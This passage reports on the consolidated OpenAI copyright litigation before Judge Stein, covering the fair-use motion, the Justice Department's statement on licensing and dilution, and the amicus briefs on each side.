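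The largest dispute is the OpenAI litigation in Manhattan, which combines suits by newspapers, digital publishers and a proposed class of book authors. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's ruling will be the first on news publishers' claims. Stein had not ruled when Hendrix reported on the case on 11 November.

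The Department of Justice told Stein that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licensing fees, and that the fees would go disproportionately to established media. It took no position on whether a licensing system would be workable. The department also said that the Copyright Office's view of dilution deserves no deference. Sag considers the statement a major victory for OpenAI, but Stein is free to ignore it.

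Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reports that 29 of the 56 amicus briefs support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither. Kang works for Authors Alliance, which filed a brief against the dilution theory. At least 44 of the briefs discuss dilution, and only the licensing market drew more comment. Labour unions in the creative industries quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre fiction writers would worry about "us substituting for them on Amazon". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answers that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market.

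The amici also disagree about competition among AI companies. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that supports stronger competition policy, argues that OpenAI's unlicensed copying harms competition, while the government thinks that mandatory licensing would harm it. The Copyright Alliance (2026) tells Stein that robust markets for training licences exist and relies on *Texaco*. Unlike Chhabria's opinion, that decision and *TVEyes* bind him, but so do *HathiTrust* and *Authors Guild v. Google*.
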